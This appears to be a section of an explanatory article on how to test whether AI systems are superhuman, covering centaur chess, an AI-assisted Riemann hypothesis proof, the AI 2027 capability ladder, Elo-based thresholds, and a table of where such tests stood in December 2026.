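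The answer depends on how much time the people have. In a game with one minute a side, a human partner would only slow the program down, so the program would pass this test even if the partner could have found better moves in an hour. A program that still gains nothing when the partner has a week to think must be better in quality and not just speed, or already close to perfect. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The people may be adding nothing there because the play can't be improved enough to change the result, as in noughts and crosses.

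AI has not clearly passed this test in mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. It built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, but Stepanov's technique doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had supplied.

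Many mathematicians see the proof as an example of what Hindustan Times calls "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone. But nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge, so we can't tell how much he added. Researchers could make this kind of comparison with the Erdős set by giving half of the problems to a system alone and the other half to the same system with an expert, then swapping the halves.

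Genewein and colleagues point out that even if a system gained nothing from human help, people would still have to decide which results were useful to them.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, defines a series of capability levels, starting with coding. A "superhuman coder" exists once an AI company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must code for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together the agents would do as much coding as 900 copies of the engineering staff, if every engineer were as good as the best one. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard in all the mental work of AI research, including choosing experiments.

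A weakly superhuman system could reach these two levels, because they require mainly speed and numbers, while the higher levels require quality. The gap between a "superintelligent AI researcher" and the company's best human researcher must be twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. The project's recent definition of ASI applies the same rule to virtually all cognitive tasks, with the median professional in place of the median researcher.

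Chess ratings show how sensitive this rule is to the choice of professional. Carlsen's record rating is 2882. If the median professional is rated 2200, the gap is 682, and a program would need 2882 + 2 × 682 = 4246 to qualify. The best program in 2024 was rated 3643, well short of that. If the median professional is instead a grandmaster rated 2500, the threshold drops to 3646, and the same program misses it by only three points. Most kinds of work have no comparable rating, so the size of the gap would largely be a matter of opinion.

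By OpenAI's own figures, AI is still some way from the lowest of these levels, the superhuman coder. The company's agents fail at most of its research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and a superhuman coder would have to do the coding tasks among them well enough to replace the engineers.

### The same result sooner, or a result out of reach

Most of these tests can detect weak superhumanity, because they can show a system matching people in less time. The Navier–Stokes proof, the coding levels and a quick pass on the Einstein test would all be evidence of it. Scores on tests that ordinary people already pass completely, such as ARC-AGI-3, can show that a system has caught up with people but not that it has surpassed them.

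A test for strong superhumanity has to remove the advantage of speed. One way is to slow the machine down, which eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters in the persuasion experiments. A system that kept its lead under the same restriction would have to be better in some other way. Another way is to give the human participants as long as they want, but if the test takes decades, its results will come too late for current decisions.

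A quicker method would replace the people with an older AI system that is roughly human-level at the task. Researchers could run it for a very long time, or in many copies, on problems that a newer system solves easily. If the older system eventually succeeded, the newer one would only be faster or more reliable. If it made no progress even with a thousand times the computing power, the difference would look more like the one between a person and Vinge's dog. That would be evidence but not proof, because the older system might still have a tiny chance of success.

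Another clue is whether experts can learn the reasoning behind a system's answers. If they can use it on new problems after a few months, people could probably have found it themselves. If they still can't after years of good teaching, and the system's answers keep passing every check, the system may be thinking in a way that people can't. Experts have hardly begun to study the reasoning behind the Riemann proof.

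The table shows where the tests stood in early December 2026.

| Test | Reference group | Who or what checks the answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, $300 each | Everyone who has tried them | Lean | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68, four other systems none |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Everyone who has tried it | Lean and mathematicians | Mathematicians think the proof is correct but hard to learn from |
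| Riemann hypothesis | Everyone who has tried it since 1859 | Lean, with several independent checkers | Proof certified; a mathematician guided the AI; prize undecided |
| General relativity from the knowledge of the early 1900s | Einstein | Measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight | No known pass |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of two human papers | The same authors | They rejected both AI results |
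| DeepMind's bar for ASI | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | No practical method | Nobody has tried it |
| Human help adds nothing | The same system with human partners | Results with and without the partners | Passed in chess by about 2016; unclear in mathematics |
| Superhuman coder | An AI company's best engineer | The company's own coding work | Not reached on OpenAI's figures |
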